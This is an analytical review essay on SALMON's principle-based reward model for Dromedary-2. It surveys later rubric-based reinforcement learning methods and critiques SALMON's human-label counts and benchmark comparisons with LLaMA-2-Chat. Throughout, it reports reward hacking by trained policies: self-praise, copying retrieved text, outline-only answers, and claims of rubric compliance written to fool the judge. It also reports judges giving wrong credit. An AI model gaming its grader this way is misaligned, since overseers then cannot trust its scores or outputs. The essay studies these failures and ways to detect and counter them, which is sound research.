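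The written prohibition on self-praise worked on the reward model because a person had recognized a fault that automatic methods may not have corrected. The obvious way to avoid human labels would be to have the judge compare the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on the results. That could easily have made the self-praise worse, because the judge preferred the answer with self-praise 80% of the time. *The Flip Side of RLHF*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, keeps improving the reward model during training by using the value function to grade the policy's current answers. This approach might have had a similar problem, since SALMON's value model is a copy of the reward model and would probably have started with the same bias toward praise.

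The method's main limit is that somebody has to notice a hack and describe it well enough for the reward model to recognize it. Annotators who compare two answers don't have to do either. If self-praise or some habit that nobody has named yet irritates them, their choices will count against it. New comparisons can therefore correct faults that the developers never thought of, as long as annotators can see them.

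All three of SALMON's hacks are easy to see. For example, anyone who reads twenty answers will notice that many end by praising themselves. False statements are harder to spot, and harder to forbid because a principle can direct the reward model to errors it is able to detect but cannot supply knowledge it lacks. The fourteen principles already included instructions to favor reliable facts and penalize falsehoods, yet Sun and colleagues list invented information and reasoning errors among Dromedary-2's remaining problems, and suspect that the reward model's limitations are partly responsible.

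Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they found the hacks by manual inspection, and suggest automating the search. They cite work in which a language model describes how two collections of text differ. A developer could give such a model answers from before and after PPO and ask what had changed. The model would not need to judge which answers were better, so it might report an increase in self-praise even if it tended to rate self-praising answers too highly. A person would still have to decide which changes were faults.

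*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) goes further by deliberately searching for unusual, low-quality answers that the reward model scores highly. The paper also warns that a reward model's uncertainty doesn't reliably indicate the quality of answers similar to its training data, so developers can't rely on it to find the model's mistakes. A deliberate search could reveal a weakness like the one for self-praise before the policy learns to exploit it. Adding 26 words to some existing test pairs was enough to find that weakness in SALMON.

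## Adding rules during training in later systems

Sun and colleagues found SALMON's three reward hacks by reading the policy's answers, then wrote a principle against each. A policy can develop new hacks throughout training, so someone has to keep reading its answers. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used language models for part of this work. Their rewards were based on rubrics, unlike SALMON's.

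### How a rubric produces a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually written for one particular prompt. A language model acting as judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of its verdicts. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, use the formula

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, J(c_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

where $c_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ is its weight and $J$ is the judge's verdict of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criteria with negative weights describe faults. A rubric for the compost question might look like this:

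| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Lists suitable kitchen and garden waste | +10 |
| Explains how to balance wet and dry material | +5 |
| States how often to turn the heap | +3 |
| Praises its own quality | −5 |

An answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 15/18, or 0.83. With a closing line of self-praise it scores 10/18, or 0.56.

The developer therefore sets the penalty for a fault, and the answer's score drops by that amount whenever the judge detects it. In SALMON, a prohibition is an extra sentence in the input of a trained network, and its effect on the score depends on what the network has learned. Penalties in a rubric also add up, so two moderate faults can outweigh a larger merit, which could not happen under SALMON's labeling rule. Because the judge gives a verdict on every criterion, developers can see which one a policy is exploiting.

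*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes such rubrics from general principles fixed before anyone has seen the prompt. SALMON's fourteen principles are general ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write a rubric for each question from a reference answer, and one of the rubric's four categories, "Pitfall", covers common mistakes. A rubric can include warnings from the start, but only about mistakes anticipated when it was written.

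Most of the systems below train with GRPO, a variant of PPO that needs no value model. The policy samples a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer in the group meets a criterion, or every answer fails it, that criterion doesn't affect which answers the training favors.

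### Zero reward for self-praise

The self-praise seen in SALMON also appeared in later training with rubrics. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, found that their policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria in early training runs. They examined answers with abnormally high rewards, sorted the recurring patterns, and wrote a rule against two of them: praising the user's question in the first sentence, and praising the answer itself. They applied the rule in all later stages of training.

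Their rule is far more detailed than SALMON's single sentence. It gives a language model step-by-step instructions for checking the answer, with examples of what does and does not violate the rule. "This is a great question" counts as a violation, while "Physics is an objective science" does not, because it describes physics and not the response. The rule covers only favorable comments, so it would allow an honest caveat that SALMON's broader principle would forbid. The penalty is also harsher, since an answer that breaks the rule gets a reward of zero whatever its other merits.

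Huang and colleagues report that the rule allowed longer training runs by preventing sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless, but they give no figures for this. Their final model gained an average of 5.2 points across seven benchmarks, mostly of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, but that gain reflects the whole method. The evidence that the rule improved the policy is therefore about as weak as SALMON's, although it helps that a second group encountered the same hack and chose the same kind of remedy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites a third team, whose models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge, and who added criteria against it.

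### DR Tulu's rules for each prompt

DR Tulu-8B searches the web and writes long answers with citations. At each training step, GPT-4.1 receives a prompt, the answers the model has just written, the searches behind them and the current rubric, then writes new criteria. Positive criteria describe strengths or information that the rubric does not yet cover, and negative ones describe common bad behavior, including reward hacking. The paper's example is copying retrieved text word for word, which raises the score for accurate citation. GPT-4.1-mini scores the same answers against the updated rubric, so a new criterion can affect the model immediately.

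This is close to the automated search that Sun and colleagues suggested for SALMON. It may not need an especially strong model. Shao and colleagues repeated the first 1,000 training steps using Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from, to write the criteria and judge the answers. The average benchmark score rose 4.4 points above the SFT model's, compared with 5.7 points using the GPT models.

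The negative rules may not last long, however. After each step, the training program deletes criteria on which all the answers scored the same, then keeps a limited number of the rest, choosing those whose scores have the largest standard deviation. For a yes-or-no criterion, the standard deviation is 0.5 if half the answers break it, 0.33 if one in eight does, and zero if all or none do. This favors rules against hacks that are common but not universal. Once the policy stops using a hack on a prompt, the program deletes the rule against it, and GPT-4.1 would have to identify the hack again if it returned. Each prompt also has its own rubric, so a rule written for one prompt does not apply to the others. A single SALMON principle, by contrast, covers every prompt for as long as it stays in the input.

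Training with only the initial rubrics lowered the average score by up to 2 points, and the gap widened during training. Shao and colleagues attribute this to new knowledge that the policy finds and the new criteria capture, though the gap would also be expected to widen if fixed rules fall behind the policy. They report no run that removes only the negative rules and no count of copied passages, so the benefit of forbidding hacks remains unmeasured.

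### AMARIS and its memory of past hacks

*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) addresses the problem of forgotten rules. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, writes a report on each answer that includes any sign of reward hacking, with the evidence and a confidence level. GPT-5.1 summarizes these reports, searches a database of earlier reports and rubric changes, and then revises the rubric or leaves it unchanged. In a "defensive" update, it checks whether a bad behavior has appeared before and how earlier rubric changes turned out, and changes criteria or weights to discourage the behavior. It can also raise the standard when the policy has mastered the current criteria.

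GPT-OSS-120B both assigns the reward and checks for reward hacks, so its report may miss the same hacks it rewarded. But the model answers a different question in the report than in scoring, and it also has a reference answer where one exists.

Much of the paper's evidence concerns a single rubric shared by all prompts, the setting closest to SALMON's list of principles. One experiment compared four ways of using such a rubric, keeping the starting model, data and amount of training the same. GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult science questions, and HealthBench scores answers in medical conversations against criteria written by physicians.

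| Rubric during training | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Initial version, never changed | 38.9 | 33.7 |
| Rewritten without memory | 39.1 | 33.9 |
| Final AMARIS version, fixed from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 |
| Rewritten with memory | 41.2 | 35.5 |

Rewriting the rubric without memory added 0.2 points on each benchmark, which could easily be noise. Training from the beginning with the final rubric recovered 2.0 of the 2.3 points gained on GPQA-Diamond and all of the gain on HealthBench. So most of the benefit came from having better criteria, not from changing them while the policy trained. Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.3 points on GPQA-Diamond to adapting the criteria to each stage of training, but that is less than the variation they found when they repeated the test on one trained model.

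This lesson should also apply to SALMON. A developer could train a trial policy, collect principles that counter its reward hacks, and restart training from the original policy with the full list.

These are benchmark scores, though, and the comparison does not separate the effect of defensive updates from the effect of those that raised the standard. The monitoring also uses about 2.7 million tokens per training step, or more than a billion over the 400 steps, while SALMON needed a person to read a batch of answers and write three sentences.

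*Reward Engine* (2026) repairs the reward before training instead. It tests the reward against counterexamples, accepts a repair only if the reward still handles the earlier cases, and then freezes the reward while it is in use. SALMON's pairs with added self-praise would make good counterexamples. Testing the reward model on answers with honest caveats could then show whether the new principle had made it penalize those too. This method would catch only the hacks that a person or search procedure had found in advance.

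### What the judge misses and what the rubric omits

Rubric grading can fail because the judge gives credit for a criterion that the answer does not meet, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured both problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Every 25 steps, three stronger models checked the criteria for which the policy had newly received credit. The researchers counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

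| Judge during training | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, much of what the policy learned was how to get credit it didn't deserve. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of the gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising.

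About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met one part of a criterion but missed another. SALMON's reward model doesn't produce separate verdicts that can be checked this way, but it could easily make a similar mistake, because a single principle determined each of its training labels.

A different weakness was that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check, and found that criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to verify correctness or confirm that something is absent carried 8.6%. After training with the stronger judge on medical questions, the policy met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%.

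Under these weights, avoiding faults adds little to the policy's reward. By a rough calculation, including more content raised the reward by 0.902 × 14.9 = 13.4 points out of 100, while the extra faults lowered it by 0.086 × 2.0 = 0.2 points. Failing every criterion of the second kind would have lowered it by only 4.4 points.

The answers did get worse by other measures. The three stronger models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers had become longer and contained more false claims. Better judging could not have prevented all of this, because the judge mostly checked whether things were present. The researchers note that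 their evidence is correlational and leave adding negative criteria to future work.

SALMON's principles are better balanced as written. About seven of the fourteen ask at least partly for correctness or for the absence of something: Honest and Accurate, Ethical, Candor, Privacy Protection, Stand-Alone, Consistent Reasoning and Numerical Sensitive. The 90.2% figure therefore does not apply to SALMON. The pressure towards longer answers probably does apply, since SALMON dropped its Concise principle and added a length bonus on general questions. Each extra claim in a longer answer could also be false without the reward model recognizing it.

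Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely the policy is to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric requires. It stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the stronger models' scores peaked. SALMON could use the same test, without human ratings, by putting its fourteen principles in the prompt. But SALMON's best policies came after only 100 to 200 steps, so an error of 100 steps would be large.

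### Claims of compliance in place of answers

In *OPD Before RL* (October 2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues reported an extreme case of self-praise. They first fine-tuned a policy on answers from a larger model that could see the rubric, then trained it on science questions with Qwen3-32B as judge. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the policy described the steps that a derivation would have, said that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer the maximum score of 1, and gave 0.648 to another policy's answer, which included actual formulas.

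After 600 steps, a search for key phrases flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers as containing mentions of the rubric or claims of their own quality. The researchers had the same judge grade the flagged answers again, this time instructing it to give no credit for such claims alone. The flagged answers lost an average of 0.57 each, which lowered the policy's average score from 0.830 to 0.404.

An added instruction therefore corrected this judge, much as an intervention principle corrected SALMON's reward model in the self-praise test. This supports Sun and colleagues' basic idea using a newer model and claims that a policy had learned to make, whereas SALMON's test used one fixed passage. But the regrading came after training, and nobody used the corrected judge as the reward to see whether the policy would start answering the questions or find another trick.

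The policy might find another hack, though the evidence is slight. The larger model had been told to maximize the rubric score, and Wang and colleagues suspect that its answers claimed compliance, that the policy learned to imitate these claims, and that reinforcement learning then amplified them. In a separate run without that instruction, the policy learned to write outlines of answers that received credit without the required content. This resembles another of SALMON's hacks, giving general advice about a problem instead of solving it.

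A different first stage worked much better. The policy wrote its own answers and was trained to match the next-token probabilities of the larger model, which could see the rubric. After the same reinforcement learning, the phrase search flagged only 1.7% of this policy's answers, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The training before reinforcement learning can therefore matter more than a rule added later. Self-Align also trained Dromedary-2 on answers from a model prompted with principles, so SALMON's self-praise could have started in the same way. A simple check would be to count self-praising phrases in the Self-Align data.

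### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes some rules at random instead of adding them. At every training step, it ignores a fraction $f$ of each rubric's criteria, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns no reward on the steps that leave it out. GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 measured quality on benchmarks outside the training data. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, ignoring about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's score from 28.2 to 30.1 on difficult HealthBench prompts and from 50.4 to 57.4 on the research questions in ResearchQA.

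Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the ordinary policy fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, and the policy with half the criteria missing fell 16.4. The two policies' peaks were about equally high on the medical prompts and 2.3 points apart on ResearchQA, so a developer who could recognize the peak and stop training there would gain much less from dropout.

Random removal affects narrow gains more than broad ones. Suppose one answer leads another by 10 points, either because of a single criterion worth 10 or because of ten criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, the average lead falls to 5 in both cases. Its standard deviation is

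$$\sqrt{f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2}$$

which is 5 for the single criterion and 1.6 for the ten. Training on the narrow lead is much noisier, which may slow the policy in learning to exploit it. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains the results.

SALMON had done something similar in 2023, drawing three of its fourteen principles each time. This left out 79% of them, a larger fraction than any that Yang and colleagues tried. In their medical runs, dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria helped, but dropping 60% gave a result half a point worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality. That limit may not apply to SALMON, because its reward model also learned to judge general quality during preference pretraining and does so whichever principles are in its input.

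Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results at every model size. SALMON's list has a few such overlaps, including Candor with Honest and Accurate, and Comprehensive with Analytical Structure.

Yang and colleagues use the same reduced rubric for every answer to a prompt, because otherwise an answer could score higher just by being judged on easier criteria. SALMON compares each reward with the value model's estimate. If that estimate doesn't account for the three principles drawn, an ordinary answer can look good because those principles were easy to satisfy.

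The larger difference is that a random draw can remove any source of points in a rubric reward, but not in SALMON's reward model. Every point in a rubric reward comes from some criterion, so dropping the criterion removes the points. In SALMON, self-praise raised the score under both helpful and safety principles, so redrawing the principles would have done little to discourage it.

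## The human input behind Dromedary-2 and LLaMA-2-Chat

SALMON's main attraction is how little human labeling it seems to need. Sun and colleagues make the case in a table near the start of their paper, which includes these four models:

| Model | Demonstrations | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dromedary-2 (70b) | 6 | 0 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat (70b) | 27,540 | 1,418,091 |
| OpenAssistant (30b) | 69,614 | 39,670 |
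| Guanaco (65b) | 9,846 | 0 |

A demonstration is an example answer, and a preference label is a choice between two answers. Dromedary-2 is listed with zero preference labels, but its reward model went through preference pretraining on 320,000 existing pairs before training on any synthetic preferences.

### Where the 320,000 pairs came from

SALMON took half of the pairs, 160,000, from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Meta counts about 166,000 pairs in this collection, so SALMON used nearly all of it.

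The other half came from SHP, the Reddit dataset that the SALMON paper misleadingly calls synthetic. Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues at Stanford built it from 18 forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. They took posts that asked a question and paired up the replies, which people had written and other people had voted on.

Raw vote totals are a poor guide to quality because earlier comments have more time to collect votes. The dataset therefore relies on pairs in which the later comment has the higher score. If one person answers a question about raspberries at 9 a.m. and gets 40 points, and another answers at noon and gets 90, the noon answer counts as the better one. If the scores were reversed, the pair would be useless, because the morning answer might have scored higher only because it was visible for longer.

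No language model wrote or judged anything in SHP. Sun and colleagues may have used the word "synthetic" because nobody compared the two comments directly and the preference is inferred from votes. But their own synthetic preferences come from a language model's judgments, so a reader could easily conclude that 160,000 of the pretraining pairs involved no people.

SHP's labels are human judgments, but they are noisier than a crowdworker's choice because Reddit scores are public and a high score attracts further votes. The pairs also overlap, so 160,000 pairs represent far fewer than 160,000 independent judgments. A single post with 50 comments could in principle supply 1,225 pairs.

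### An uneven counting rule

Dromedary-2's zero is correct if the table counts only labels that people made for the model in question, because HH-RLHF and SHP already existed. LLaMA-2-Chat's figures also fit this rule. Its 1,418,091 labels are the ones Meta commissioned, and they exclude about 1.5 million public comparisons that Meta's researchers also sampled from. Its 27,540 demonstrations exclude the public instruction data that Meta used at the start of fine-tuning.

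The rule fails for Guanaco, however. Its 9,846 demonstrations are a subset of *OpenAssistant Conversations*, which volunteers wrote for a different project. Guanaco should have zero demonstrations if public data doesn't count, and Dromedary-2 should have 320,000 preference labels if it does. Guanaco's zero for preferences is also doubtful, because its developers kept only the conversations that people had rated highest.

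The inconsistency is more obvious in a second table, in the appendix, where Sun and colleagues give Dromedary-2 six "labeled examples" and place it among models with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Counting HH-RLHF alone would put it above that limit. The same table lists 140,000 labeled examples for Vicuna, an open chatbot trained on conversations in which ChatGPT wrote the answers. Sun and colleagues therefore count machine-written answers as labels for Vicuna but leave out the choices people made when counting labels for Dromedary-2.

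If public preference pairs are counted for both models, Dromedary-2 used 320,000 pairs and LLaMA-2-Chat used between 1.4 and 2.9 million, depending on how much of the public data Meta's sampling included. LLaMA-2-Chat then used between four and nine times as many pairs as Dromedary-2. That is still a large reduction for Dromedary-2, though much less dramatic than zero against 1.4 million.

### Six examples, one of them borrowed

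The six demonstrations are example conversations in the Self-Align prompt. In one, a user asks for a program to sort a list, and in another, a user asks about the weather and the assistant explains that it has no real-time data. LLaMA-2-Chat learned to imitate Meta's 27,540 demonstrations directly, whereas these six guided the base model as it wrote its own training answers to 150,000 prompts, so each example could influence every answer.

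The first Dromedary used five examples, and Dromedary-2 added a sixth, a list of ideas for a ten-year-old's birthday party. The paper's introduction describes all six as "manually" crafted, but the appendix explains that the birthday example comes directly from FastChat, the open-source code behind Vicuna. Sun and colleagues added it to encourage answers that open with an overview, go into specifics and end with a summary. They found that the model did better with this improved prompt, even without the separate training step that had taught the first Dromedary to give fuller answers.

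The paper does not state who originally wrote the birthday example, or whether a person wrote it. If a chatbot did, a little of a stronger assistant's style entered Dromedary-2 through its prompt. Sun and colleagues present the model as trained without the help of such assistants, and exclude from the first table any model that learned from their output. One party-planning answer would hardly overturn that claim, but it would matter a little because it helped shape so many other answers.

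The count also leaves out Dromedary-2's training prompts, most of which were written by people. Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts. Sun and colleagues avoided that work by reusing existing prompts, which any other developer could also do.

### The 31 principles

The paper's abstract gives the number of human-written principles as 31. That is the 17 in the Self-Align prompt plus the 14 for reinforcement learning. Several other sentences went into the training:

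| Principles | Sentences | Included in the 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Align | 17 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 14 | Yes |
| Labeling the synthetic preferences | 10, of which 5 are also on the reinforcement learning list | No |
| Negative versions of the labeling principles | 10 | No |
| Intervention principles | 3 | No |

Without the five duplicates, the total is 49. The number of distinct ideas is smaller, because the Self-Align and reinforcement learning lists both include principles on ethics, candor, creativity, numbers and the user's language. The exact count matters little for the comparison with Meta, since a person could write 49 sentences in an afternoon, and Meta also gave its annotators written guidelines for judging helpfulness and safety.

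The count of human labels also leaves out the reading that Sun and colleagues did to find the three reward hacks, because they recorded no labels. This reading was human feedback on the answers of the model in training, which is what Meta paid its annotators for, but it reached the reward model as three sentences instead of thousands of choices. The paper doesn't report how many answers the researchers read or how long it took, though the work was surely a tiny fraction of Meta's annotation effort.

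Developers also make many other decisions by looking at results, such as how large a length bonus should be or when to stop training. Neither team's count includes these decisions, and it would be hard to say which ones it should include.

### The authors' side

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* names two main difficulties with preference data. Collecting it is costly and complicated, and the comparisons need to use answers from the model being trained. Public datasets solve only the first, and none of SALMON's 320,000 pairs included an answer from Dromedary-2. Sun and colleagues set out to replace RLHF's comparisons of the current policy's answers, and they did so without any new human comparisons.

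The SALMON paper discloses the public data in its section on datasets, and argues that RLHF's constant need for new labels limits the use of existing open preference data. It also describes training LLaMA-2-Chat and the plain base model with SALMON, and reports no new human comparisons for those runs either. A reward model is more useful if a developer can reuse it on several policies without collecting new labels for each.

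SALMON leaves out what may be its best argument, which is that if Dromedary-2 is the better assistant, access to public human preferences can't be the reason. HH-RLHF and SHP are both on Meta's list of public datasets, so LLaMA-2-Chat's developers drew on the same two collections and then added 1.4 million comparisons of their own. Those comparisons were also longer, averaging about 800 tokens each, compared with about 250 for Anthropic's helpfulness pairs.

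But that argument is about the comparison with Meta. It doesn't support the abstract's statement that SALMON aligns a model "using only a small set of human-defined principles", which is wrong if "only" has its usual meaning. The difference would matter to a developer working in a language or profession with no published preference data. Preferences don't necessarily transfer from one subject to another. The Stanford team warns that a model trained on Reddit's cooking forum will do poorly at predicting preferences on its car forum. The developer would have the principles but not 320,000 relevant pairs, and SALMON's results don't show how well the principles would work alone.

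### From "eliminating" to "reducing"

Sun and colleagues softened one of their claims when they revised the paper. In the conference abstract, when the title still called the reward model "principle-following", they described SALMON as "eliminating the traditional reliance on exhaustive online human preference collection". In the later version, whose title used "instructable" instead, they wrote of "reducing the reliance on the collection of online human preferences".

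"Online" here means collected on the current policy's answers during training. Even the first wording was therefore compatible with using existing human preferences. It was also accurate, since Dromedary-2 used no online preference labels, and "reducing" understates this.

"Reducing" is the better word for a claim about what a developer needs, though, because the paper has no evidence that intervention principles can do everything that fresh comparisons do. The authors give no reason for the change, and in the later abstract they kept the neighboring claims of "only a small set of human-defined principles" and "full control" over the reward model's preferences.

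The claim therefore holds only for new labels. Sun and colleagues trained an assistant with no new preference labels, at most six new demonstrations and a few dozen written sentences, whereas Meta commissioned more than 1.4 million annotations for a model of the same size.

### The run without preference pretraining

To test the stronger claim, someone would have to repeat the whole pipeline without preference pretraining. The reward model would train on the synthetic preferences alone, and PPO would then proceed with the same prompts, principles and bonuses. It would also help to run PPO with the reward model that had only the public pairs, to find out how much the synthetic preferences add. The paper reports only one of the three combinations in full:

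| Reward model's training data | Accuracy of the reward model | Policy trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Public pairs, then synthetic preferences | Reported | Dromedary-2 |
| Public pairs only | Reported | None reported |
| Synthetic preferences only | Not reported | None reported |

The paper's accuracy tests hint at what the missing run might find. The pre-PPO version of Dromedary-2, which judged the synthetic preferences, had no training on human preference labels. It scored about 3 points below the reward model trained only on public pairs on helpfulness, and 16 points below it on harmlessness, where it did little better than chance. A reward model without human preferences might therefore still recognize a helpful answer fairly well while being close to guessing about harm. The harmlessness gap probably comes from the labels by Anthropic's crowdworkers rather than from SHP, because SHP's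 creators chose pairs that reflect helpfulness and advise against using it to reduce harm.

The estimate is rough, partly because the reward model had trained on the collection that the test pairs come from. The judge might also do better with one detailed principle at a time, as in the labeling stage, than with a direct question about harm. And a reward model can be more accurate than its judge if the judge's errors are random enough to cancel out, although about 9,800 examples may be too few for that. The missing run would need no new labels, since it only leaves out a stage of training.

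## Chat quality compared with LLaMA-2-Chat

Sun and colleagues compared Dromedary-2 with LLaMA-2-Chat on three sets of chat questions, using GPT-4 as the judge. Dromedary-2 did better on MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench but worse on AlpacaEval, which has ten times as many prompts as either of the others.

### MT-Bench before and after PPO

MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding, and each question has a follow-up. In one example, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence begins with the letter A. GPT-4 reads one model's conversation at a time and grades each answer from 1 to 10, so a model's score is the average of 160 grades.

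*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) supports trusting GPT-4 as a judge. It compared the verdicts of language models with those of 58 experts and thousands of online users. Strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. LMSYS, the research group that built MT-Bench, reports in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) that GPT-4's grades for single answers also match human preferences well.

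| Model | Both answers | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7.94 | 8.08 | 7.81 |
| Dromedary-2 | 7.37 | 7.77 | 6.96 |
| Dromedary-2 before PPO | 6.91 | 7.48 | 6.34 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 6.88 | 7.04 | 6.73 |

Dromedary-2 finished 0.49 points ahead of LLaMA-2-Chat, and PPO supplied 0.46 of them. Before any reinforcement learning, the two models were already level.

That tie may be the most surprising result in the table. Before PPO, Dromedary-2 had been trained only on Self-Align's data, with no human preference labels, whereas Meta had collected more than a million for LLaMA-2-Chat. Either Self-Align is a remarkably good substitute for RLHF, or MT-Bench misses much of what Meta's human feedback improved. A score for LLaMA-2-Chat before RLHF would help decide which, but the SALMON paper doesn't include one.

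Before PPO, Dromedary-2 was level with LLaMA-2-Chat only on average. It was 0.44 points ahead on first answers and 0.39 behind on second answers. PPO added 0.29 points on first answers and 0.62 on second answers, turning the deficit on follow-up questions into a small lead. Most of the lead on first answers came from Self-Align.

The improvement on follow-ups is surprising, because Sun and colleagues kept only the opening message of each conversation for both stages of training, so the policy was never trained to answer a second question. It may have had more room to improve there, since it started from 6.34. Even after PPO, its score drops by 0.81 points between the first answer and the second, compared with 0.31 for LLaMA-2-Chat, whose training data included longer dialogues.

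### The margin of error on 80 questions

Sun and colleagues report no error bars and no grades for individual questions, so the uncertainty of the 0.49-point lead has to be estimated. Let $s$ be the standard deviation, from question to question, of the difference between the two models' scores. The standard error of the average difference is then

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{80}} \approx 0.11\,s$$

and 0.49 is more than two standard errors only if $s$ is below about 2.2 points. That could go either way. On an essay question, both models might get 8 or 9. On a mathematics problem that one model solves and the other gets wrong, the grades could differ by five points or more.

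A few questions could also account for the whole lead. If Dromedary-2 scored four points higher on ten questions and tied on the other 70, its average lead would be 0.50. MT-Bench has ten questions in each category, so a large advantage in one category could produce the whole lead. The SALMON paper gives scores by turn but not by category.

GPT-4's 80% agreement with people doesn't make a close result more reliable, because agreement depends heavily on how different the answers are. Meta's helpfulness reward model, for example, did little better than chance on pairs that annotators found nearly equal. A consistent preference by the judge for a certain kind of answer would skew the result more than random errors, which would tend to cancel over 160 grades.

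The comparison also uses only one trained version of each model. A second PPO run with a different random seed would produce a different policy and score, and the formula above doesn't account for that variation.

### AlpacaEval and the reversed order

For each of AlpacaEval's 805 single-turn prompts, GPT-4 compares the model's answer with one from Text-Davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins. LLaMA-2-Chat won 92.66% and Dromedary-2 won 88.32%. Sun and colleagues put these results in the appendix, where they describe Dromedary-2 as "slightly" behind.

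The difference looks larger in losses, with Dromedary-2 losing the equivalent of 94 comparisons and LLaMA-2-Chat losing 59. By the Bradley-Terry formula, these win rates imply that LLaMA-2-Chat would win about 63% of direct comparisons with Dromedary-2. This estimate assumes that results against an older, weaker model carry over to a comparison between two stronger ones.

The AlpacaEval gap, which counts against Dromedary-2, is also less likely to be due to chance in the sampling of questions than the MT-Bench gap, which favors it. If the two AlpacaEval win rates are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 1.5 points, so the 4.34-point gap is almost three standard errors.

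Comparing a few other models shows where the two benchmarks disagree:

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7.94 | 89.37% |
| Dromedary-2 | 7.37 | 88.32% |
| Vicuna-33b | 7.13 | 88.99% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 6.88 | 92.66% |

ChatGPT, Dromedary-2 and Vicuna-33b score within about one point of each other on AlpacaEval. LLaMA-2-Chat ranks last on MT-Bench but first on AlpacaEval. The benchmarks therefore disagree mostly about LLaMA-2-Chat, most likely because they test different things. Three of MT-Bench's eight categories are reasoning, mathematics and coding, and half of its grades are for follow-up answers. AlpacaEval consists of single instructions, most of which request information, advice or writing.

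Human ratings give some support to LLaMA-2-Chat's higher placing. Meta had people compare it with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts, with three raters per prompt, and *Llama 2* reports that LLaMA-2-Chat won 36% of the comparisons and tied 31.5%. That leaves 32.5% for ChatGPT, which makes the two about equal. On MT-Bench, LLaMA-2-Chat is 1.06 points behind ChatGPT, more than twice Dromedary-2's lead over LLaMA-2-Chat. So people may not notice a half-point difference on MT-Bench. But Meta chose the prompts itself and included no coding or reasoning questions, on which ChatGPT may well have been stronger.

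Vicuna-Bench is an older set of 80 single-turn questions. In the first Dromedary paper, Sun and colleagues noted a preliminary evaluation in which GPT-4 rated the chatbot Vicuna at over 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In the SALMON paper, they present the Vicuna-Bench results only as a chart and conclude that Dromedary-2 outperforms LLaMA-2-Chat. The prompts they reproduce include requests to introduce oneself as a medieval knight at a banquet and to imagine that Vincent van Gogh had been successful in his lifetime. Such prompts have no single correct answer for the judge to check, so style and detail can strongly affect its ratings.

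### What the comparison holds constant

Dromedary-2 and LLaMA-2-Chat come from the same base model, so neither had a larger network or better pretraining. Neither was fine-tuned on answers from a stronger assistant, except for the birthday example that Sun and colleagues took from Vicuna's code. A later version of the *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* warns that GPT-4, as a judge, may favor models fine-tuned on its own outputs, but this bias should not affect a comparison between these two.

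Almost everything else about the two models' training differs. More than half of Dromedary-2's training prompts came from people's conversations with ChatGPT, which may resemble benchmark questions more closely than the prompts that Meta's annotators wrote. Meta also put far more effort into safety, and a model that refuses a harmless request will get a low grade from a judge looking for a helpful answer. Because the comparison covers all these differences at once, even a better result for Dromedary-2 wouldn't show that its reward model with written principles was responsible.

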